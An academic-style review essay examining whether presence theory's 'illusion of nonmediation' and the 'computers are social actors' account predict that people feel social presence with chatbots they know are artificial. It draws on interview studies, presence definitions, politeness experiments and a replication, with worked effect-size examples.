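# Does the "illusion of nonmediation" predict that people feel a social presence in conversational AI they know is a machine?

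## The question and the terms it needs

Social presence is the sense of being with, and communicating with, another social being. Researchers first studied it in people who talked to other people through telephones, video links and text. With conversational AI, software such as ChatGPT that replies in ordinary language, no person is at the other end. Some users who know this still confide in the software, thank it, or feel that it understands them.

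One such user is a man aged between 35 and 44 who uses chatbots more than once a day, for companionship among other things. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed him as P4, one of 21 American users, for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*. He said that chatbots display empathy because of their training but have none. He also said that you get to "fake yourself into believing that they really do have empathy", and that this is a little more comforting. Almost all of the 21 regarded AI empathy as a programmed simulation, but participants still described telling chatbots sensitive things that they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

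P4 describes something he lets happen, whereas other people report an impression that simply arrives. In *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress*, Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues (2026) had 100 employees of a large US technology company work through a stressful situation with a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One employee knew it was software but still sensed that it was "trying to be understanding". Another found it annoying precisely because it was a chatbot. Technical knowledge does not rule out attachment either. Tait (2026), in *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here’s what they said about their partners*, describes Rob, a software engineer who wrote the platform that runs his AI girlfriend of 18 months.

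Such accounts show that the combination occurs, but they are a poor guide to how often, since Cao and colleagues recruited only people who had already perceived empathy in a chatbot. They also lack a comparison. P4 might feel much more comforted if he believed that a person was typing, and researchers cannot find that out from an interview.

Presence research, the field most relevant to this question, grew up around telecommunication and virtual reality. In *A Systematic Review of Social Presence*, Oh, Bailenson and Welch (2018) distinguish immersion, which is what the equipment can deliver to the senses, from presence, which is what the person experiences. Presence can be the feeling of being in a virtual place (telepresence), of a virtual body being one's own (self-presence), or of being with someone else (social presence). Short and colleagues, who introduced the idea of social presence,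 treated it as a quality of the medium. A video link, for example, carries facial expressions that a letter cannot. Walther later objected that people adapt and, given more time, can become as close through text as face to face.

In 1997 Matthew Lombard and Theresa Ditton defined presence in general as an "illusion of nonmediation", in which a person perceives a mediated experience as if it were not mediated. This definition is hard to apply to a partner who is openly a machine. Oh and colleagues write that without social presence the other is "merely experienced as an artificial entity and not a social being". Disclosure, which here always means telling the user that the system is artificial, would seem to make people more likely to experience it that way. But it is not obvious that P4, who knows that his partner is artificial, does so.

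### Who or what is talking

Much of the evidence comes from experiments with virtual humans, computer-animated characters that speak or gesture like people. In one trial, a virtual therapist guided people with a fear of heights through treatment in a virtual-reality headset. *Virtual Humans in Virtual Reality Mental Health Research* (Wei, Freeman and Rovira, 2025) reviews 79 studies, including this trial.

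A virtual human is an agent if a program controls it and an avatar if a person does. In *It doesn’t matter what you are!*, von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues (2010) give the example of Max, an agent whose software selects his next sentence and computes his gestures. A player's character in the online game World of Warcraft is an avatar. Wei and colleagues complain that virtual-reality researchers often write "avatar" for any virtual human. In the AI industry, "agent" now usually means a system that carries out tasks on its own, but this report does not use the word in that sense.

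Perceived agency is a participant's belief about who is in control. This belief can be false, and experimenters rely on that when they tell participants that a program is a person, or the reverse.

Conversational partners also differ in where their words come from, which a participant often cannot see. A scripted agent uses utterances that somebody wrote or programmed in advance. Woebot, a mental-health chatbot that leads users through exchanges modelled on cognitive behavioural therapy, worked from scripted templates. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that when a user gives half an answer, or three answers at once, such tools typically move on to the next step regardless.

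A human-operated system looks automatic, but a hidden person runs all or part of it. Researchers call this a "Wizard of Oz" design. In a 2015 experiment by Pan and colleagues, 24 men talked with a virtual human who was either shy or confident. Wei and colleagues classify this experiment as partly human-operated. In such set-ups, the computer animates the character, and the operator makes it respond to what the participant has just done.

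Hill (2025) explains in *She Is in Love With ChatGPT* that ChatGPT predicts which word should come next, using patterns learned from vast amounts of online text, and that its training also draws on people's ratings of its replies. Nobody writes the replies beforehand. The ratings matter for social presence because they favour answers that people like to receive.

Real systems mix these types. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' stress chatbot asked 11 questions in a fixed order, while GPT-4o wrote the acknowledgements and follow-ups. One participant found the result "not human" because the sequence seemed predetermined. Most learned systems that people use at home have no animated body, so they are not virtual humans. Applying a finding about Max to ChatGPT therefore requires justification. Human-operated systems need particular care because a participant who is told "this is a program" and warms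 to it may be responding to choices that a hidden operator made and no program of the time could have made.

### Three questions inside one

Asking whether people "still" feel a social presence after disclosure runs together three questions that need different evidence.

- Does any social presence survive when people know that the partner is artificial?
- Does disclosure lower it?
- Does it match what people feel with a human partner?

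To test whether social presence survives the knowledge that a partner is a machine, researchers need a baseline that is barely social, such as an online form or a figure that never responds. A middling questionnaire score is not enough by itself, because there is no agreed score at which social presence begins. To test whether disclosure lowers social presence, researchers have to compare people who were told the partner is a machine with people who were not, and keep the partner's behaviour the same. To test whether a machine matches a human in social presence, they need a comparison partner who is human, or at least one whom the participant believes to be human.

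The answers can differ without contradicting each other. Suppose people rate social presence from 1 to 7, and the averages are 2 for an online form, 4 for a chatbot after disclosure, 4.5 for the same chatbot without disclosure, and 5.5 for a person. People then still feel social presence after disclosure, but less than they do without it and less than they do with a person. One writer could cite the gap between 2 and 4 as evidence that people respond socially to machines they know to be machines, while another could cite the gap between 4 and 5.5 as evidence that people tell machines and humans apart. Both would be right, and much of the disagreement in this literature is of this kind.

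### Two ways to vary what people know

Many experiments use a human-or-AI label, an instruction that tells some participants that their partner is a person and others that it is an AI. In an early example, a 2010 experiment by von der Pütten and colleagues, participants talked about themselves to an animated character. Some believed that the character was an agent, and others believed that it was an avatar controlled by a person. The researchers also varied whether the character gave listening feedback, so that they could compare the effects of belief and behaviour. In the language-model version of this design, a researcher takes replies from one model and tells half of the readers that a person wrote them.

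In the other comparison, everyone uses a system they may well already recognise as AI, but only some see a label or recurring reminder that it is AI. This is much closer to how a disclosure rule affects a person who has deliberately opened a chatbot app.

A human-or-AI label changes what people believe if they accept it, so careful experimenters ask afterwards whom participants thought they were talking to. An AI notice may only remind people of what they already knew. If a notice doesn't affect social presence, that may be because knowing about the AI makes no difference, or because people all knew from the start.

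If people feel more social presence with a partner labelled "a person" than with one labelled "an AI", the "AI" label may have lowered their ratings, or the "person" label may have raised them. Distinguishing these effects requires a group given no label, which many experiments lack. The size of a label effect is therefore not a reliable guide to what a notice will do.

A study that compares a real person with a real chatbot varies both what participants believe about their partner and how that partner behaves. It may show that people feel less social presence with the chatbot, but not whether this is because they know it is a machine or because of how it converses.

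### Measuring social presence

Researchers usually measure social presence with a questionnaire. After the conversation, participants rate their agreement with a set of statements, often from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"), and the researcher averages the ratings. A made-up but typical statement is "I felt that I was with someone who was aware of me."

Questionnaire wording matters more than usual when half of the participants have just heard that their partner is a program. Oh and colleagues describe social presence as a feeling of being with a "real" person. If an item uses that description ("I felt that I was with a real person"), someone in the AI group may disagree because the experimenter has told them otherwise. Their score then drops, although their feeling of company may not have changed. Embarrassment can also distort answers, since it sounds foolish to admit to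 feeling company with a machine. Von der Pütten and colleagues recount that participants in the early experiments of Clifford Nass and his colleagues denied treating computers socially, although their behaviour suggested that they did.

Behavioural measures avoid the embarrassment. In virtual reality, for instance, researchers record how close participants come to a virtual human. People keep further from a stranger than from a pillar, so a participant who keeps a similar distance from the figure is treating it, in that respect, as a person. Other experimenters count smiles or the small noises people make to fill a silence, or measure how much participants reveal about themselves (self-disclosure, which is unrelated to disclosure in the sense used above).

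None of this behaviour directly measures what a person feels, and thanking a chatbot is the clearest example. TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?* reports a survey in which 67% of American AI users said they were polite to it. Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, suggests in *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships* that many people say "please" and "thank you" because being kind matters to them, not because they are confused about how the software works. She offers no data for this, but the possibility means that thank-yous can't be counted as a measure of social presence. What people report in questionnaires can differ from how they behave, so a study that measures only one doesn't establish the other.

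### Effect sizes and equivalence tests

Studies use different scales, so researchers convert their results into a common unit. The usual one is the standardised effect size *d*, the difference between two group means divided by the pooled standard deviation:

*d* = (mean of group A − mean of group B) ÷ pooled standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their group's average. The pooled standard deviation combines the two groups' standard deviations into one number. When the groups are the same size, it is the square root of the average of the two squared standard deviations.

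In an invented experiment with 80 people, 40 are told that their partner is human and give an average rating of 5.0, while the other 40 are told that it is an AI and give 4.4. The standard deviation is 1.5 in both groups, so *d* = (5.0 − 4.4) ÷ 1.5 = 0.4. A common rule of thumb treats 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. If the scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.4 means that about 66% of the "human" group score above the "AI" group's average, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

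This invented result is not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data, runs from −0.07 to 1.27 points, so the label may have had no effect or a large one of more than a full point. A researcher who concludes that "people respond to both in the same way" is treating the failure to find a difference as evidence that there is none. This mistake is easy to make with small samples, which many experiments with virtual humans had.

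An equivalence test checks whether two groups are practically the same. Before collecting data, the researcher chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. Suppose the margin is 0.3 points in either direction, which here equals a *d* of 0.2. The researcher then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a true difference above +0.3 and one to rule out a true difference below −0.3. At the usual 5% level, this amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. In the experiment with 80 people, that interval reaches up to 1.16 points, so the test fails. If an experiment instead had 500 people in each group, the same spread, and a gap of 0.06 points, the interval would run from −0.10 to 0.22 and the test would pass. Neither experiment finds a significant difference, but only the second supports a claim that the groups are practically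 the same.

A difference can even be statistically significant and still pass as equivalent. With 5,000 people in each group and a gap of 0.1 points, the 95% interval runs from 0.04 to 0.16, which is above zero and well inside the margin. The result also depends heavily on the margin chosen. If the researcher with 500 people per group had chosen 0.2 points instead of 0.3, the same data would have failed the equivalence test.

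## What the illusion of nonmediation says about knowing it is a machine

Lombard and Ditton (1997) defined presence as "an illusion that a mediated experience is not mediated". They wanted this definition to cover six earlier ideas of presence, including the warmth a medium allows between people, the realism of what it shows, and the feeling of being somewhere else. Their leading examples were virtual reality and simulation rides, but they thought the telephone, radio and television also produced presence, to a lesser degree.

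Lombard, Reich and colleagues (2000) explained in *Presence and Television* that the illusion is "perceptual" because it involves how a person's senses, thoughts and emotions continuously respond to their surroundings. It occurs when the person "fails to perceive or acknowledge the existence of a medium" and responds as they would if the medium were not there.

Taken literally, this would exclude P4, the man who told interviewers that chatbots have no empathy, because he readily acknowledges that he is talking to a machine. Lombard and Ditton did not intend that. According to *Presence and Image Quality* (Bracken, 2005), they held that users of any current or likely future medium can say accurately, when asked, that they are using one. They did not mean a psychosis in which people consciously confuse the mediated with the real.

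The fullest version of the definition appears in the International Society for Presence Research's *The Concept of Presence* (2000), and grew out of a discussion among presence scholars on an email list that spring. *The Concept of Presence* defines presence as a psychological state in which technology generates or filters at least part of a person's experience, but at least part of the person's perception "fails to accurately acknowledge the role of the technology in the experience". It adds that, except in the most extreme cases, the person can correctly say that they are using the technology, but at some level and to some degree their perceptions overlook that knowledge.

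The society illustrates the degrees of presence with three people. A television viewer who sees a small box showing pictures of people and places has no presence. The user of an advanced virtual-reality system has partial presence, since they may be thinking about the equipment but still perceive that they are inside the place it displays. Someone in a sophisticated flight simulator may forget the simulator for short periods, during which presence is greatest. A user who has just read that a chatbot is an AI can at most resemble the virtual-reality user, who has the experience despite knowing about the technology.

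The society admits that nobody knows what processing produces presence, but it suggests some ways a person could feel it while knowing that technology is involved. Perhaps perception runs automatically and the person never considers the technology. Or perhaps perception runs in parallel streams, only one of which registers the technology. A person in a headset would then know that a virtual knife is an image and still perceive it as a sharp object. With a chatbot, one stream might register generated text while the other registered somebody noticing that the user is upset. The society says only that this "may be" so and cites no experiment. It also suggests that people can encourage their own sense of presence by turning their attention away from reminders of the technology, which is close to what P4 meant by faking yourself into believing.

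### The argument in premises

From these materials one can build an argument about conversational AI:

1. Presence is a partial failure to register the role of technology in an experience.
2. A person can fail in this way while knowing, and saying correctly, that technology is involved.
3. Conversational AI supplies the cues that bring the failure about.
4. Users will therefore feel a social presence even after someone tells them that the system is artificial.

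The opening premise is a definition, so no experiment can refute it, but it may still be a poor description of what people feel. In *The Philosophy of Presence*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi calls it a model of presence as "epistemic failure", or a failure to know something. He objects that it describes presence only by what is missing. He also argues that if presence consists in failing to notice the technology, a surgeon who operates on a distant patient through a robot must stop being present as soon as she notices the equipment. Floridi finds this absurd, since she is operating on the patient whatever she notices.

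He proposes instead that being present means being observable, which depends on the features an observer can detect. A swinging branch is present to a simple motion detector but absent to one that also requires body heat. A person is telepresent in a distant place if they are observable there as well as where they physically are.

The surgeon is a good counterexample to a theory of where people can act, but Lombard and Ditton were describing an experience, and she might well operate successfully without feeling that she is in the room. Floridi's own account also helps little with disclosure, because telling users that a chatbot is artificial doesn't change what they can observe it doing. On his account, the chatbot would be exactly as present as before, whatever they felt.

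His objection does raise a difficulty, though, because people may get some of what they value in a social partner without overlooking anything. A printed verse on a sympathy card can comfort someone who doesn't at any level take the card for a friend. If chatbots comfort P4 in that way, he is comforted without the illusion, and a questionnaire about warmth or closeness would not distinguish his response from one that involved it. Wirth and colleagues (2007), in *A Process Model of the Formation of Spatial Presence Experiences*, similarly criticise Lombard and Ditton's definition because it requires a medium but does not separate presence from other responses to media. John Waterworth, another presence researcher, argues that a usable definition should lead to measures that distinguish a change in presence from a change in something else.

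The second premise, that people can overlook a medium they know is there, has better support, at least for places and movement. Lombard and colleagues showed 65 students short video clips filmed from the viewpoint of someone moving fast, on either a 12-inch or a 46-inch television. Students with the large screen thought the movement was faster, reported a stronger sense of physically moving, and had higher skin conductance, a measure of arousal. Both groups presumably knew they were watching television, so a difference in knowledge cannot explain the difference in response. But the bigger picture may simply have been more exciting, which would not prove that anyone overlooked the television.

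This premise and the conclusion also concern different kinds of knowledge. The proviso covers people who know that they are *using* technology, whereas what people learn from disclosure is that their *partner* is technology. A woman on the telephone knows that she is using a telephone and is right to think that she is talking to her brother. A man on a dating site knows that he is using an app but wrongly believes that the chatbot writing to him is a person. Both satisfy the proviso, but neither has been in the position of P4. Evidence that people feel present in a virtual room while aware of the headset is therefore only indirect evidence that they will feel they have company while aware that nobody is there.

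The society extends its claim to machines as partners, writing that a computer can lead "even an experienced user" to follow social norms if it responds in real time, uses human language and fills a social role such as teacher or bank teller. ChatGPT does the first two by design and will take on almost any role a user asks for. Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026) note in *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising …* that chatbots built on language models routinely call themselves "I" and use the language of thought and feeling. The third premise is therefore true in the sense that the social cues are present.

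It is less clear whether the cues have much effect. Ferrario and colleagues describe a 2025 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies, in which Klein found that humanlike cues in text-based systems had a small positive average effect on users' social responses. The effect varied with the type of cue and how structured the conversation was. Ferrario and colleagues add that in some settings humanlike cues backfire, because they can seem uncanny, make an angry customer angrier or frustrate experienced users. Klein's small average is not decisive evidence against the premise, because such experiments usually compare a chatbot that has more humanlike cues with one that has fewer, and the plainer chatbot still answers in sentences. If most of the social response comes from being answered in sentences at all, adding a name or an emoji would change little. Klein also pooled attitudes,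 trust, rapport and behaviour, so the result is not an estimate for social presence alone.

A more serious gap is that the argument mentions only cues, which are just one of the causes that the society lists. The society also lists characteristics of the user, including willingness to suspend disbelief and knowledge of the technology. Disclosure changes the user's knowledge but not the system's cues, so the argument leaves out the one cause that disclosure affects. The premises therefore show that informed users can feel a social presence, but not that they will.

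### How presence breaks

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other has arrowheads pointing inwards. Measuring the lines doesn't make them look equal. If the illusion of nonmediation worked the same way, telling people they were talking to a machine would not weaken it.

According to the International Society for Presence Research, external events or a person's own thoughts can "break" presence, reducing or ending it, by making the person consciously aware of the true nature of the experience. Text on a screen may be one such reminder. Bracken compared high-definition with standard television by showing 95 students a 13-minute film of Japan. The film contained no text or graphics, and she notes, citing Lombard and Ditton, that both were likely to remind viewers that they were watching something made. A line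 on the screen that reads "You are talking to an AI" is also text, and it refers to the technology explicitly. Bracken's experiment cannot show how much such a reminder matters, since neither group saw one.

So the same body of theory gives reasons to expect both that presence will survive disclosure and that disclosure will end it. In the previous section's invented ratings, a chatbot scored 4.5 out of 7 without disclosure and an online form scored 2. If the chatbot still scores 4.5 after disclosure, the user's knowledge has not changed their perception. If it scores 2, disclosure has ended the presence. If it scores 3.5, the presence is partial. A researcher can describe any drop from 0 to 2.5 points in the theory's terms.

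The theory could accommodate even a rise in presence after people are told that their partner is a bot, although it holds that awareness of the technology reduces presence. Someone who suspects a bot may spend the conversation looking for signs of one. Once told, they may stop looking and so think about the technology less, even though they know more about it.

The theory also leaves open how long a break lasts. The society says presence occurs from instant to instant, but does not settle whether it comes in degrees at each instant or is simply on or off, in which case what feels like a degree is a running total. Suppose a user's social presence, measured every minute of a 20-minute chat, stands at 5, falls to 2 for one minute when an AI notice appears, and then recovers. The average is (19 × 5 + 2) ÷ 20 = 4.85, only 0.15 below that of a user who saw no notice. With a standard deviation of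 1.5, this is a *d* of 0.1, and an experiment would need nearly 1,600 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the notice appeared at the start and presence never recovered, the average would be 2, and a handful of people would be enough to detect the difference. Both would be breaks in the society's sense, but a questionnaire at the end could miss the one-minute break, and a researcher might report that the notice had no effect.

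*Why Presence Occurs* (Kwan Min Lee, 2004) observed that researchers had made few attempts to explain why people can feel presence at all. That helps to explain why the prediction is loose. Without an account of what makes perception overlook the technology, nobody can calculate how strongly a given piece of knowledge will interfere with presence. *Presence Theory*, a 2017 encyclopedia entry by Lombard, Lee and colleagues, describes theory in the field as fragmented and at an early stage, and lists "testable and falsifiable propositions" among the things the field should eventually produce.

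### Whether "nonmediation" fits a machine partner

In a video call, the medium stands between two people. If they stop noticing it, each perceives the other, a real person, more or less as they would across a table. With a chatbot, there is nobody behind the technology for the user to perceive. Lombard and colleagues describe a person who responds as they would if the medium were not there, but without the medium, a chatbot user would have no partner to respond to.

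The society's statement divides social presence into types, and two of them could seem to cover a chatbot. One, "social actor within the medium," is the feeling of two-way communication with someone when the communication is really one-way. For example, a viewer feels personally addressed when a newsreader looks into the camera and says good evening, although the newsreader can't see or hear them. The society allows the figure on the screen to be artificial, so an animated museum host that greets visitors and ignores their replies would qualify. ChatGPT does not, because its replies depend on what the user types. Scripted chatbots fall somewhere between. When Woebot moved on to its next step regardless of a half-finished answer, the communication was briefly nearly as one-way as the newsreader's.

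The type of presence that fits conversational AI is "medium as social actor", in which a person perceives that they are communicating with another entity that is in fact "merely a technology or medium". The user may not notice the effect, but one who does might remark that it seemed like a person. *Presence Theory* (Lombard et al.) likewise counts people's social responses to computers as a form of presence, because users overlook the role of technology.

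This keeps chatbots inside the theory, but it means that people can overlook the technology in two different ways. In the video call they overlook a channel, whereas in "medium as social actor" they overlook what their partner is. A chatbot user may forget the phone in their hand and feel in direct touch with ChatGPT, while never forgetting that ChatGPT is a program. An AI notice would then correct no illusion about their partner, because they would already have in mind the fact it discloses.

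The change also affects what researchers should compare. The society holds that studying presence requires comparing people's responses to technology with their responses in situations without it, usually face to face. For a video call, the obvious comparison is the same two people talking in a room. ChatGPT has no face-to-face version, so researchers have to choose a human stand-in, and the result depends on whether they choose a friend, a therapist or a stranger on a helpline.

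Kwan Min Lee's rival definition avoids some of this trouble. *Presence, Explicated* (2004) defines presence as a state in which people experience virtual objects "as actual objects in either sensory or nonsensory ways". Applied to a chatbot, that means experiencing an artificial social partner as an actual one, without having to overlook the medium. Because the definition includes nonsensory experience, it also suits text chatbots, which have no face or voice. Lee's definition describes chatbots better than the illusion of nonmediation does, but it predicts no more, because it does not specify how much disclosure should weaken the experience either.

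### Whether being answered is an illusion

Both definitions assume that the social impression is mistaken in some way. This is easy to show for a newsreader, but for a learned system, whether the impression is mistaken depends on which part of it we consider.

A user writes that her sister is moving to Lisbon on Friday and that she is dreading it, and the chatbot asks whether she dreads the distance or the goodbye. She has the impression that it replied to what she said, and she is right, because it would have asked something different if she had written about a lost job. She may also have the impression that it understood her. Whether it did depends on what understanding requires, and people who know exactly how the system works disagree about that. She may feel that it cares, though almost all of the chatbot users whom Cao and colleagues interviewed would call that a simulation. She may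 even suppose that a person is typing, which is false, and this is the only impression that the words "this is an AI" directly contradict.

Social presence might also survive disclosure because it rests at least partly on being answered. The machine does answer the user, so telling her it is a machine corrects no mistake about that. Any part of the feeling that rests on believing in a person should disappear once she accepts that there isn't one. This explanation doesn't require her perception to overlook anything, as the illusion of nonmediation does. An experiment that found informed users still feel a social presence would be consistent with both explanations, so it could not favour either on its own.

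It also means that "illusion" describes older systems better than newer ones. Users who felt that a rigid script was listening were often wrong about what it could take in, but users are usually right when they feel that a language model has picked up a detail from three messages ago.

A defender of the illusion can answer that responsiveness alone doesn't explain social presence. A search engine responds to what people type, but few of them feel that they have company. Phrasing the same information as "That sounds hard. Is it the distance you're dreading, or the goodbye?" adds something that responsiveness doesn't account for, and the defender would say that this is where people perceive the program as somebody. This is a good argument, but it limits the illusion to one part of the experience, and a standard questionnaire score doesn't separate that part from the rest.

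### The best case for the concept

A definition doesn't have to make predictions, as a theory does. A definition of pain is useful even though it doesn't tell a doctor how much aspirin will relieve it. On this view, Lombard and Ditton identified a kind of experience, and later researchers had to find out what strengthens or weakens it. Two possible explanations are that people respond mindlessly to social cues, and that a partner's label as human or machine matters only until the partner behaves convincingly enough.

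The concept also allows that people can feel accompanied by a partner they know is a machine without being confused or pretending. Philosophers have independent reasons to separate such feelings from beliefs. Dokic (2024), in *The Feelings of Presence*, distinguishes the feeling that something is present from the feeling that it is real, and uses virtual reality as a test case because the two can shape experience there in different ways. If he is right, a figure in a headset can feel present without the user feeling, let alone believing, that it is real. Dokic writes about perceived objects, and words on a screen may not work in the same way, but with his distinction P4's remark can sensibly be read as saying that the chatbot's concern feels present to him although he doesn't take it to be real.

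To predict social presence, the illusion of nonmediation needs evidence that part of users' perception overlooks the machine, and that evidence cannot be the feeling of presence itself. Otherwise the reasoning is circular, because the feeling is both what the overlooking explains and the only evidence for it. Experiments on phone calls show how to get separate evidence. In a shared room, a faint voice often means that the speaker is far away. On a telephone, loudness depends on the equipment and the volume setting, so a listener who took the telephone into account would ignore it when judging distance. *The illusion of nonmediation in telecommunication* (Zhang, Lakens and IJsselsteijn, 2015) reports three experiments in which the intensity of a voice nevertheless biased listeners' judgements of how far away their partner was. This specific error follows from treating a mediated voice as an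 unmediated one, and it need not involve any feeling of warmth or company.

A text chatbot has no loudness to vary, but a researcher might use pauses instead. When a friend takes a while to answer "Do you like my poem?", most people suspect that the answer is no. A researcher could delay a chatbot's replies at random, so that the delays were unrelated to what it said, and tell all the users that it was an AI whose speed depended on network traffic. If users still read reluctance into the longer pauses, part of their perception would be treating a technical delay as a person's hesitation. If the pauses made no difference but the same users reported as much social presence as ever, that would count against the idea that social presence means overlooking the technology. Adding a group who believed that a person was typing would show how much weaker the error becomes when people know that they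 are talking to a machine, which the definition leaves open.

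## Why people might respond socially to something they know is a machine

If people still feel a social presence after learning that their partner is a machine, something unaffected by that knowledge must be producing the feeling. In the 1990s, Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass of Stanford University offered a possible explanation, that people automatically apply to media the rules they apply to one another, whatever they believe about the machine. Researchers call this claim "computers are social actors", or CASA, when it is applied to computers.

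Reeves and Nass (1996) argued in *The Media Equation* that people respond socially to media because of how the human brain evolved. For nearly all of human history, anything that behaved socially was a person, so a brain that assumed this was almost never wrong. People still have that brain, so by default, Reeves and Nass wrote, they ignore the fabrication in modern media "as if the technology itself were invisible". This is close to the definition of presence that Lombard and Ditton published a year later.

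In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) put more weight on learning. They took the term "mindlessness" from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who used it for behaviour in which people follow a familiar script without considering whether it fits. For example, someone might answer "you too" when a waiter says "enjoy your meal". They know the waiter is not about to eat, but they don't consider this when they reply. If social responses to computers work like this, telling users that a chatbot is artificial would not by itself stop those responses, because a mistaken belief was not causing them.

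### The politeness experiment

People who ask about their own performance usually get kinder answers than a third party would. Reeves and Nass's example is Ed Koch, a mayor of New York who liked to ask crowds "How am I doing?" A voter might tell Koch he is doing well but tell a pollster he is not. The answers Koch hears will also be more alike, because politeness makes them all more positive. Reeves and Nass predicted that a computer asking about itself would get higher and more uniform ratings.

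In one experiment, 22 people learned facts about American life from a computer that displayed only text and buttons. All used computers daily, and many wrote programs. Each read 20 facts, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date, and reported after each one how much they already knew. The experimenters said that the computer would choose further facts based on these answers, although everyone received the same ones. The computer then gave a test, marked it, and displayed a message saying that it had done a great job as a tutor. Half of the participants rated the tutor on that same computer, while the other half crossed the room and answered the same questions on another one.

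Compared with participants who moved to another computer, those who rated the tutoring computer on that same computer scored it higher on 20 of 22 adjectives, including "competent" and "friendly", and their ratings varied less. When the researchers afterwards explained their prediction, every participant denied having been polite to a computer and said they never would be. In a second experiment, participants gave franker ratings on a paper questionnaire than on the tutoring computer, so the result did not depend on where the other computer stood. In a third, the computers used recorded human speech instead of text, and the pattern was the same and no stronger.

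Reeves and Nass had a good reply to the suggestion that participants were being polite to the programmer. Nobody reported thinking about a programmer, and people who used both computers assumed the same programmer was behind them, so changing computers should have made no difference. Their case that the politeness was unconscious is weaker, because it rests on participants' denials, and someone who had knowingly been kind to a computer might be too embarrassed to admit it to a researcher. They also dismissed the idea that people willingly suspend disbelief, because no participant described doing so. But P4, the chatbot user who spoke of faking yourself into believing, describes something very like it.

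Every participant knew that the tutor was a computer, so the experiment can help show whether any social behaviour survives that knowledge. It can't show whether the knowledge makes a difference, because no group believed the tutor was human. Reeves and Nass wrote that the computers "got the same treatment that people would get", but the experiment had no human tutor for comparison. In *Media Inequality in Conversation*, Shechtman and Horowitz (2003) gave all participants the same scripted text partner, and those who believed it was a person in the next room did much more to build a relationship with it. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) similarly found that people worked harder to impress an interviewer they believed was human.

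Reeves and Nass did not report asking the participants whether they felt that they were with someone. Many would probably have said no, given how firmly they denied being polite. The experiment is therefore evidence that informed users behaved socially, but it does not show whether they also felt that they had company.

### What counts as a warning

Reeves and Nass wrote that people accept media as real "absent a significant warning that we've been fooled". The line "You are talking to an AI" looks like such a warning. If it is one, their theory implies that disclosure can interrupt the social response.

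They did not define "significant", but their experiments show that merely knowing cannot be enough, because the participants knew they were using a plain computer and were polite to it anyway. The word "fooled" narrows the exception further, since it applies to the man on the dating site who took a chatbot for a person but not to someone who deliberately opened ChatGPT.

Reeves and Nass's remarks about films suggest how a warning might work. A frightened viewer can repeat "it's only a movie" and feel less afraid, but then has trouble following the plot. Reeves and Nass thought that people can think their way out of a social response in the same way, but that this takes effort and people rarely manage it for long or when they are tired or busy with something else. If the same holds for chatbots, social responses would dip while the user is thinking about the notice and recover once she returns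 to the conversation. A reminder after every reply might do more than a single banner, partly by making the conversation hard to follow. This is an extrapolation, since the politeness experiments included no warnings.

### Replications of the early computer studies

In 2022 Evelien Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment at Radboud University in the Netherlands, using the original scripts. To keep the computer from seeming human, the scripts had it call itself "this computer", never "I", and use no emotional language. Heyselaar (2023) reports in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* that 74 participants used the same computer to rate the tutor and 58 used an identical one in the next room.

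According to Heyselaar, the average rating in the original study was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the different one. In the replication, it was 5.7 on both. Answers in the original were also more uniform on the same computer, but this difference did not appear in the replication.

Converting both results to *d* shows how far apart they are. The test statistic *t* is the difference between two averages divided by its standard error, and for two groups of sizes *n*₁ and *n*₂:

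*d* = *t* × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

Heyselaar gives the original *t* as 3.5, with ten people per group (20 in total, slightly fewer than the 22 in the book). That makes *d* about 1.6, a very large effect, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.6 to 2.6. The replication's *d* was −0.03 (95% interval about −0.37 to 0.31). The intervals do not overlap, so the replication contradicts an effect of the original size. It does not show that people have stopped being polite to computers altogether, because its 90% interval reaches 0.26 and it would therefore fail an equivalence test with a margin of 0.2.

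Heyselaar argues that people respond socially to "emergent" technology because it is novel, and stop when it becomes ordinary. The original participants used computers for email and word processing, so a computer that taught them and praised itself was strange. On this view, people would stop responding socially to today's chatbots in about a generation. Heyselaar cites an experiment in which people talked to the chatbot Mitsuku over three weeks and each time rated it as less likeable and the relationship as less intimate. A 2004 experiment on computer flattery by Johnson and colleagues is harder to reconcile with this explanation. Heyselaar lists it among the failures to find a CASA effect, but participants with more computer experience responded more warmly to flattery than those with less.

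Heyselaar also suggests a more mundane explanation, that people now tend to assume computers share data. A student who rates the tutor from the next room may expect the tutor to have access to the rating, and so be polite there too. The averages fit this explanation fairly well. Both groups in 2022 gave about the same rating as the original study's polite group, 5.6, and well above its candid group's 4.5. But comparing ratings across 30 years and two countries is imprecise, and Dutch students may simply have liked the tutor more. A paper questionnaire could have helped test the explanation, since few people would expect a computer to read one, but Heyselaar left that condition out because switching from screen to paper can itself alter ratings.

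If the null result holds up, it counts more against the evolutionary version of the theory than against the learned one. Brains have not evolved since the 1990s, and Reeves and Nass said that knowledge and experience make no difference, whereas learned scripts can change within a few years. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* (2026) describes a proposed revision in which people develop separate "human-media" scripts after enough time with talking devices. A user who types "shorter" to ChatGPT without a "please" and closes the window without a goodbye may be following one. Disclosure would then help the user choose between scripts, a different role from the one Reeves and Nass imagined, and the script for chatbots might be quite friendly.

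Work on language models has mostly extended CASA by argument rather than by testing it. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) accepts Heyselaar's finding about desktop computers but assumes from the start that CASA will hold for chatbots, because they are still emerging and give richer social cues. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out that the early experiments typically used one session with a computer that followed fixed rules, whereas current chatbots can keep a history of the user and adapt to it.

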